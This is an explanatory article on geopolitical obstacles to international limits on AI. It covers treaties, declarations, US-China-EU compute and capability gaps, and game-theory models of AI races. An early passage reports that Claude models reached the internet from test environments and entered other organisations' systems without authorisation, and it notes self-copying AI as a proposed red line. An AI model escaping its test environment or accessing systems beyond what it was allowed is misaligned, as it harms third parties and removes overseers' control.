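# Geopolitical obstacles to international limits on AI: the United States, China, other non-Western powers and the European Union

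## What would an international limit on AI be, and whose consent would it need?

An international limit on artificial intelligence is any rule two or more states agree to that restricts which AI systems people in those states may build or use. Proposals range from a shared duty to report accidents to a permanent prohibition. Most concern frontier AI, which means both the work of building the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the models themselves, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

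A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters. Training consists of running data through the model, trillions of fragments of text, and adjusting the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the data a little better. That takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments, or tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 10^25 operations. One high-end AI chip of the mid-2020s, sustaining some 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 800 years for that; ten thousand of them need a month. The newest models take more. People in the field call this processing power compute, and it is the part of AI development that a government can most easily see, because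 it sits in large buildings, draws a great deal of electricity and depends on chips that very few factories can make.

The fear most specific to AI is loss of control, in which a system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. Systems have already acted against human intentions on a small scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own. Other people worry more about misuse, such as a model that helps somebody make a pathogen or break into a power grid, or about war, where armies might let machines decide when to use force. The limits people want depend on which of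 these they fear. Somebody who mainly fears bioweapons may accept rules on what a model may help with, while somebody who thinks that no one could control a superhuman system will want nobody to build it.

### From incident reports to a ban

The mildest limit is incident reporting, under which governments tell one another when an AI system causes harm or escapes its makers' control. It is barely a limit, since everyone continues to build AI. A modest version exists on paper in Article 25 of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which would have the parties exchange information about risks, including those that arise in research and in private companies.

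An agreement to prohibit certain uses of AI would go further. Campaigners call such prohibitions red lines. Three non-profit organisations arranged the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Its more than 200 initial signatories were politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They ask governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement and an independent body to put them into practice. The call leaves open which red lines to adopt, but its suggestions include prohibitions on AI in nuclear warfare, lethal autonomous weapons, the design of bioweapons, mass surveillance, and AI systems that copy themselves without human direction.

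Most of those red lines would forbid certain uses of a finished model. Self-copying, however, is something a model does, and a developer would have to rule it out before release, so a red line can also apply to development. Existing red lines are regional or bilateral. The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright, and the United States and China have agreed not to leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI.

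Pacing, which a September 2026 proposal recommends, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed one in companion bills in the US Congress, which would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal safety review is operating. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that penalties would reach up to 20 years in prison and that both bills are still in committee. The bills are national, so an international pause would need other legislatures to pass similar laws.

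The strictest limit would be a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The Sanders-Casar bills contain a national ban, and a draft US-China agreement is meant to establish an international one.

The stricter a proposed limit is, the more damage a single outsider can do to it. If ten countries report incidents to one another and an eleventh does not, the ten still learn something. But if the ten stop training larger models and the eleventh carries on, it takes the lead, and the system the ten feared may still arrive, perhaps later. Incident reporting can therefore start with whichever governments are willing, while a ban on a particular use needs the states that might otherwise engage in it. A lasting pause or ban on development eventually needs the consent, or at least the compliance, of every state that could reach the frontier while the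 limit is in force.

### One word, two official meanings

Prohibiting superintelligence requires a fixed definition of the word, but since September 2026 it has had two meanings in Washington alone. The older meaning, from AI research, is hypothetical. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the usual definition, a stage at which machines surpass human intellect in every domain. The Sanders-Casar ban uses this older meaning.

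The US executive branch uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the definition that AI already has in federal statute. U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which is broad enough to include a spam filter.

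The meaning may change again. The order also called for a new statutory definition to be proposed within 60 days, though only Congress can enact one. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, put that deadline in late November. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reported that Trump wrote on 28 November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, would soon make the term mandatory. For now, an American official who promises safe "Super Intelligence" may mean ordinary present-day software, and a foreign government that took the phrase for a position on machines beyond human ability would be mistaken.

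### Treaties, declarations and company promises

A treaty creates legal duties between states. A government signs one to show that it intends to join. Its duties begin only after it has ratified the treaty, usually with its parliament's approval, and enough other governments have ratified it for the treaty to enter into force.

Political declarations create no legal duties, and they attract signatures more easily than binding agreements. At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, Egypt, South Africa, Spain, Germany and others signed the Children First Declaration. President Macron of France, who promoted it, said the countries agreed that no AI system should reach children without prior testing, assessment and authorisation. That rule would be demanding if any of them had to enforce it. However, UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children*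 reports that they undertook to step up work in five areas, including nutrition and education, with concrete results by 2045. The red lines call of 2025 carries even less formal weight, because its signatories are individuals and it commits no government to anything.

Companies can also make promises without a treaty or statute. The most prominent recent case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated the same day as the renaming order. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. It calls on every company that trains and deploys frontier models to monitor their capabilities and alignment (whether they do what their makers intend), have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of all this. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the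 White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump called the accord morally binding. It adds no regulatory requirement, but it may have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter point out that a company that breaks a public promise can face claims of deceptive practice, or action by the securities regulator if the promise misled investors. The larger problem is that a company could satisfy all four requirements while training ever more capable models as fast as its chips allow.

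### A treaty with many signatures

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty register also listed 21 in late October (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). They are the European Union and twenty states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel.

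The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature does not restrict the development of frontier models. It covers activities in the life cycle of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, parties may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The duties concern matters such as privacy, discrimination, transparency and the right to complain.

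Article 3 excludes most of what a limit on frontier AI would have to cover, so a government could comply with the whole convention and still host the largest training run in history. The article exempts national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, which includes training new models, unless the testing could interfere with rights or democracy. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes that clause as a blanket exemption and notes that it applies to private bodies as well as public ones. Article 16 does mention a "moratorium or ban", but it covers only uses of AI and lets each party decide whether any use calls for one.

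The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the Dutch register listed only the European Union's, dated 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Ratification changed little within the EU, because the EU declared that it would meet its obligations concerning private companies through the AI Act, which it had passed in 2024.

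That leaves the home states of the leading developers not bound by the convention. The United States signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024, but has not ratified. Under general treaty law, a signatory should avoid defeating a treaty's purpose but does not have to apply the treaty. China has not signed, but this is weak evidence that it is unwilling to join. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft the convention may sign, and China is none of these. Once the convention is in force, other countries can join if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite them.

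### The objection

People who oppose a pause or a ban often grant that frontier AI is dangerous but argue that the countries that matter would not take part. They say that China has the engineers, money and ambition to build frontier AI, and that its government would either refuse a limit or sign one and cheat. In their view, Russia, the Gulf states and other non-Western powers would follow their own interests too. They conclude that a limit without China would be worse than none, because if the United States and its allies held back, the same systems would still be built, but under governments that those countries trust less. US policy has leaned the same way. Landes describes an administration that treats advanced AI as a strategic competition with China and relies on voluntary commitments at home.

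The objectors concede that the European Union would probably agree to a limit, but they argue that it builds so little frontier AI that its agreement would stop hardly any training runs. They could cite the convention as evidence, since the EU is the only one of the three largest economies to have ratified it and has the least frontier development to give up.

These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. The claim that Beijing or Moscow would refuse is a forecast, which one can test against what those governments have said and done. Whether refusal would ruin a limit depends on how quickly a state outside it could reach or pass the frontier, which depends largely on chips and talent. The dismissal of Europe assumes that a state's weight in an agreement depends only on how much AI it builds, and leaves out what the state buys or supplies.

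The objectors also oddly single out China, when the United States might stay out too. Days after the red lines call, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Any state that can build frontier AI and declines to join would have the effect that the objectors fear from China, and the United States has more of the leading developers than any other country.

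## Who can build frontier AI, and how do the American, Chinese and European industries differ?

Developers in the United States and China do nearly all of the world's frontier training, according to the commentator Poleg, who charted the estimated compute behind the frontier models in the research group Epoch AI's database. Europe has one main developer, the French company Mistral, and otherwise relies on foreign models.

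Most of the figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarises its findings on investment. The shares of compute come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, except the EU's, which comes from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Source |
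|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | at most $12.4 billion in any one country | Lynch |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | Germany 529, UK 523, France 322 | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI compute | about 72% | about 10% | under 5% (EU only) | Epoch AI; MUFG |
| Best score on the Arena leaderboard, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 1,416 (Mistral) | Stanford HAI |

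### Models, money and buildings

Epoch AI's staff call a model notable if they judge that it advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. They choose the models by hand, so the tally is not a complete count, and a small model with a clever method counts as much as the most expensive system of the year. The web version of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models instead of 50 and 30, possibly because Epoch keeps adding models to its database. The ratio is about five to three in both versions.

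One of Europe's two notable models that year was French and the other was British, so the EU had only one. South Korea had five. Britain has a larger part in frontier AI than this count reflects, because Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has its headquarters in London. Epoch AI lists the Gemini models under both Britain and the United States, but the company's owner is American.

The American lead looks largest in private investment, at 23 to 1. That ratio leaves out the Chinese state's guidance funds, which seek a return while serving the government's priorities. Lynch cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. Even if they had spent all of it in the last ten of those years, that would average about $91 billion a year across all industries, compared with $286 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025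 alone. So the guidance funds narrow the gap but can't close it. Countries other than the United States and China together received about $46 billion of private investment, and Europe got only part of that.

Counts of data centres are the least useful of the measures. Germany has more data centres than China but very little of the hardware that trains large models. Stanford HAI warns that the counts do not measure the size of data centres, their computing capacity or how much of that capacity is in use.

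### Compute

The distribution of compute matters more for a limit on training than any of this. Epoch AI's estimate tracks where AI chips have ended up since 2022, and its figure for China includes domestically made chips. Epoch AI's earlier count of large computing clusters, in May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%, with Germany and France marginal. Europe does not seem about to catch up. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, puts the European share at around 5% in 2031.

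AI developers can use chips that they don't own or that are located in another country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. Chinese developers rent some of their chips abroad, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so a country's share of the world's chips can understate the computing power available to its companies.

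Smuggling makes China's total AI compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 3% of the world's stock. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the high end, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled, but its total would still not be close to the American one.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, grants that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and trains many engineers, but argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds it back. Talent also still moves mostly from China to the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

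### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models depend heavily on the test. Stanford HAI puts it at 2.7%, a widely quoted figure, and concludes in its report that the gap "has effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39 points.

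Arena scores work like chess ratings. By the usual formula, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share of votes equal to

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With *d* = 39, P is about 56%, so voters would prefer the American model slightly more often than not. The percentage gap between the scores means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, P would stay the same but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can tune their models specifically to do well on Arena.

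Two measurements from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other on the gap between American and Chinese models. In October, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on LiveBench, another set of tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores as 83.4 for Anthropic's model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. In November, Ahmed reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 47, which is 28% lower.

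The gap between two models can be small on one test and large on another. In an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%.

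CAISI combined its test results using a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty so that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. By this measure, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 matched the level American models had reached about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be about two months. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it fixed its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions.

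A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is moving:

lag ≈ gap in points ÷ points gained by the leader per month.

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it takes about seven months to rise 8 points. But Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, have trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points and only four months since January 2026. Both findings can be true if the frontier has recently risen faster than its trend, or in jumps. A follower can therefore fall further behind in points while its lag in months stays the same.

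Comparisons over several years are harder still. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so no single set of benchmarks can track the gap from 2023 to now.

The estimates in months still agree fairly well. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by less than four. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. The strongest contrary evidence came in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, and the November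 scores show a wide gap again. Ahmed's figure of nine months is a warning about what may happen rather than a measurement. A lag of four to eight months is a fair estimate for late 2026.

### Three business models

The leading American companies keep their models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet, by subscription or by the amount of text processed. This is now the most common arrangement. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through a paid programming interface. Selling access this way brings in money for the next training run and lets a company change or withdraw a model after release.

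Many Chinese companies give their best models away as open weights. Four of the five strongest open-weight models are Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Chinese models are also cheap to run. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-July 2026 Chinese companies made all five of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and popularity there has not brought in much revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 Chinese-made language models in a price war and thinks the industry may stay unprofitable until 2030.

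The division isn't strict, since Alibaba sells access to its large Qwen3-Max without releasing the parameters and OpenAI has published an open-weight model. The industries also differ in their number of companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier AI companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Beijing would therefore have to police many more companies than Washington to enforce a limit at home.

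Open weights also make a limit harder to design, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. If every government agreed tomorrow to stop training, a state that later broke the agreement could start from the last open-weight release, a few months behind the frontier.

European companies mostly buy access to American models or download Chinese ones. BOFIT notes that several European firms, including the German engineering group Siemens, have experimented with Chinese open-weight models in their own systems. Mistral publishes some models openly and sells access to others. In March 2026 its best model on Arena was 48 points behind the best Chinese model and 87 points behind Anthropic's best, a gap that means losing about 62% of votes by the formula above. It was ahead of Meta's best, so Mistral is a real competitor, though not at the frontier. Mistral Medium 3, released in May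 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's index, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had passed the previous September.

### The factory in Taiwan

All three industries depend on chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the best ones. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but have no factories to make them, so they send the designs to TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon and buys its most advanced machines from ASML, a Dutch company. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Other companies, several of them in Taiwan, package and test the chips. Stanford HAI calls TSMC a single point of dependency, though TSMC's American expansion began operating in 2025.

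Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, is the chief exception. It uses SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, because US export controls restrict its access to foreign chips and equipment. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes SMIC's yields as poor, meaning many of the chips it makes don't work. Still, Fortune reports that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, claims to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors. If so, China could train large models without Taiwan, but not many of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

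The share might then fall. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would reach only about 11%. The forecast assumes that the controls hold and that Chinese memory makers improve no faster than Epoch expects.

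A war or blockade that stopped production at TSMC would slow frontier AI everywhere, though existing chips would keep running. The concentration of advanced chipmaking would also help governments that wanted to restrict new compute, because they would have few factories to monitor. However, Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China claims it as its territory, so it could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. It would probably have to take part in a limit through its own export rules or an arrangement with the United States.

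### Whose consent a limit needs

An international limit on AI would need the United States from the start. If every other country accepted a limit without it, only developers behind the frontier would be bound, and the leading American companies, which have about three-quarters of the world's compute, would carry on.

Whether a limit needs China's participation depends on how long it is meant to last. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the Chinese companies would need some months to catch up. Four to eight months may be too short an estimate, because they would have far fewer chips and no newer American models to learn from, whether through published methods or through distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). A three-month pause could therefore go ahead without China at little risk to the American lead, but a ban meant to last for decades could not.

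No third country is close today, but more would become able to build frontier-level systems during a long ban, because matching old capabilities gets cheaper. Olmo 3.1, an American research model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, and Stanford HAI describes their results on several benchmarks as comparable. That is generous, since Olmo scored 78% on one mathematics contest and Grok scored 93%, but the trend towards similar performance from smaller models is clear enough. In the 2030s, ten countries may be able to reach a threshold that only two can reach in 2026.

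States that use AI but don't build it or supply hardware for it would lose least by agreeing to limits. Most EU members fit this description. They would give up improvements in the models they buy, and perhaps the hope of a frontier industry of their own, but few existing jobs or profits. France has more at stake because of Mistral. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands train few or none of the leading models, but their chip, memory and machine makers would lose some of their best orders under a lasting limit on compute.

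## Why would rivals race if both fear the result?

Two governments can race towards a technology that both would rather nobody built. Part of the explanation is the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its rivals less safe, so they arm too, even if nobody meant to attack. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that this happens especially when rivals cannot tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. AI has this problem, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them.

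Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of its standard games could describe an AI race, and they lead to different expectations about a treaty.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find this structure in the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work.

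In the stag hunt, or assurance game, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the other to stay has no reason to leave, because half a stag is better than a rabbit. But a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. Both hunting together and hunting apart are therefore stable.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would break a promise of restraint even if it were certain its rival would keep the same promise. In a stag hunt, it would keep the promise if it trusted its rival enough. Which game an AI race resembles depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with the benefits of winning.

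### A worked example

Suppose two equally matched states must each decide, once and without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one races alone, a catastrophe follows with probability q and costs both states D. Otherwise the racer gains V and the other state, now behind, loses L. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is r, which is higher than q because each has less time for safety work. If they avoid catastrophe, they finish level and again get 0. A state's expected payoffs are then:

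| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 0 | −(1 − q)L − qD |
| State races | (1 − q)V − qD | −rD |

A state that expects restraint from its rival compares the two entries in the left-hand column. Restraint is its best reply only if

qD ≥ (1 − q)V,

which is the same as q ≥ V / (V + D). A state that expects its rival to race compares the entries on the right. It will race too if

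(1 − q)L > (r − q)D.

By joining the race it avoids falling behind, but it adds r − q to the chance of catastrophe.

Let V = 10, L = 20 and D = 90. Only the ratios matter. Catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so a state will match its rival's restraint only if q is at least 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. The table gives the payoffs for one pair of risks below that threshold and one above it.

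| Outcome for one state | q = 0.05, r = 0.15 | q = 0.15, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5 |
| Both race | −0.15 × 90 = −13.5 | −0.25 × 90 = −22.5 |
| It restrains alone | −0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 90 = −23.5 | −0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 90 = −30.5 |

With the lower risks, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back and −13.5 instead of −23.5 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get −13.5, although they would each have got 0 if both had held back.

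With the higher risks, racing alone pays −5, so a state that trusts its rival prefers restraint. A state that expects its rival to race still prefers to join in, because −22.5 is better than −30.5. This is an assurance game. To find how much trust it takes, let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint then pays −30.5(1 − p) on average, and racing pays −5p − 22.5(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good when

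5p ≥ 8(1 − p),

so each state restrains itself only if it is at least 8/13, or about 62%, confident that the other will.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, uses nearly the same model and finds the same 10% threshold. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks an agreement could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. Ash argues that a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that if safety advocates are right, building a superintelligence is the same act as firing it, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. The teacher replies that the threshold reaches 50% only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good, and that the loss from falling behind (L) does not affect the threshold. This is correct about which game the states are in, but L does affect how much they must trust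 each other. If L were 40 instead of 20 in the higher-risk case, each state would need to be 83% confident that the other would hold back, so Ash's fear of losing remains a serious obstacle.

Even a prisoner's dilemma leaves room for a treaty, because both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other state to join the race on equal terms. In the lower-risk case, the expected payoff from cheating is then −13.5d + 5(1 − d), which is negative once d exceeds about 27%. Detection that comes too late for the other state to catch up does not count towards that 27%. Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which each country keeps its word because the other would otherwise accelerate permanently. But the arrival of AGI ends their game, so the threat works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive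 in the next round.

### When the two states disagree about the danger

Now suppose the two states disagree, with state A believing in the higher risks and state B in the lower ones. B races, because by its own estimates racing is better whatever A does. If A foresees this, it expects −30.5 from restraint and −22.5 from racing. B's lower estimates therefore lead A to race too, although A thinks a shared race has a one-in-four chance of ending in catastrophe.

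Uncertainty about a rival's beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose both states put q at 15%, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B puts it at 5%. Then A can be at most 60% confident that B will restrain itself, just short of the 62% it needs. Scientists who convinced each government privately would achieve little unless each also knew the other was convinced.

A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may also race partly because it fears AI. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% when it races alone, 30% when only the rival races and 20% when both do, then racing alone is worth 7 to it, a shared race −18, and restraint while the rival races −41.

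### More racers, and what they know about each other

States can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that each choose a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Each team also has a capability c, set at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

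Suppose first that no team knows any capabilities, not even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

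s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Extra teams and greater enmity therefore make disaster more likely. A larger μ makes it less likely, because skill then counts for more and corner-cutting for less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

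| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will drop precautions to stay in front. But when capability matters little to who wins and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everybody's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, since a weak team that gambles is less likely to beat many rivals.

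In practice, AI developers know only partly how capable their rivals' systems are. Public tests reveal a good deal, but companies keep their newest systems private for a time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in its model of competing AI firms.

Inspections under a treaty would mainly report whether a rival was keeping its promise, which is the assurance that states in a stag hunt need. The teams in this model have no agreement and learn only how capable their rivals are, so the model does not show that such inspections would be dangerous. Inspections would do harm, however, if they also revealed that a cheating rival had nearly caught up.

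Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine what happens when one state starts ahead. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one of their cases, the winner gets everything and capability largely determines who wins. Their formulas for this case imply that, if neither state is ahead, each will match the other's pause when catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, it will match a pause however mild the catastrophe, but the laggard will do so only if catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. When this ratio is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses even though the laggard races. At the ratio of nine used in the worked example, both pause.

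This makes the state that is behind more likely to hold out if both fear AI equally. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested human players, is consistent with this. Players in anonymous pairs chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. However, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader loses little by pausing because it can still win the contest while it pauses. A lasting ban would remove that chance.

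### Three risks of racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the United States would be unwise to race even if it considered only its own interests. It might lose the race or provoke a war, and whoever won might lose control of the AI.

The risk of war comes partly from automation, which leaves commanders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two states might each believe that they would win. A state that expected to fall permanently behind might attack first. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this possibility, because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They add that the same complacency would lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Racing increases that risk because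 it leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and lets the least cautious developer set the pace.

The worked example leaves out war. If the danger of war lowered the value of a shared race by another 5 points in the higher-risk case, to −27.5, a state would need to be only 3/8 (about 38%) confident of its rival's restraint to hold back itself. A government that took all three risks seriously would therefore need less trust in its rival.

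Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing at all. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and they think that mainly Americans promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. Their evidence is mostly public behaviour, which would not reveal a secret programme. Their doubt still matters because, in an assurance game, a state that announces a race gives its rival a reason to start one.

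They recommend that states share what they learn about AI safety, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this research would make any race safer, but it might make restraint harder to sustain. If it cut q from 15% to 5% and r from 25% to 15%, the payoff from a mutual race would rise from −22.5 to −13.5, but the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would be tempted to race even if it trusted the other to hold back. Safety research would remove that problem only if it made even a mutual race acceptably safe.

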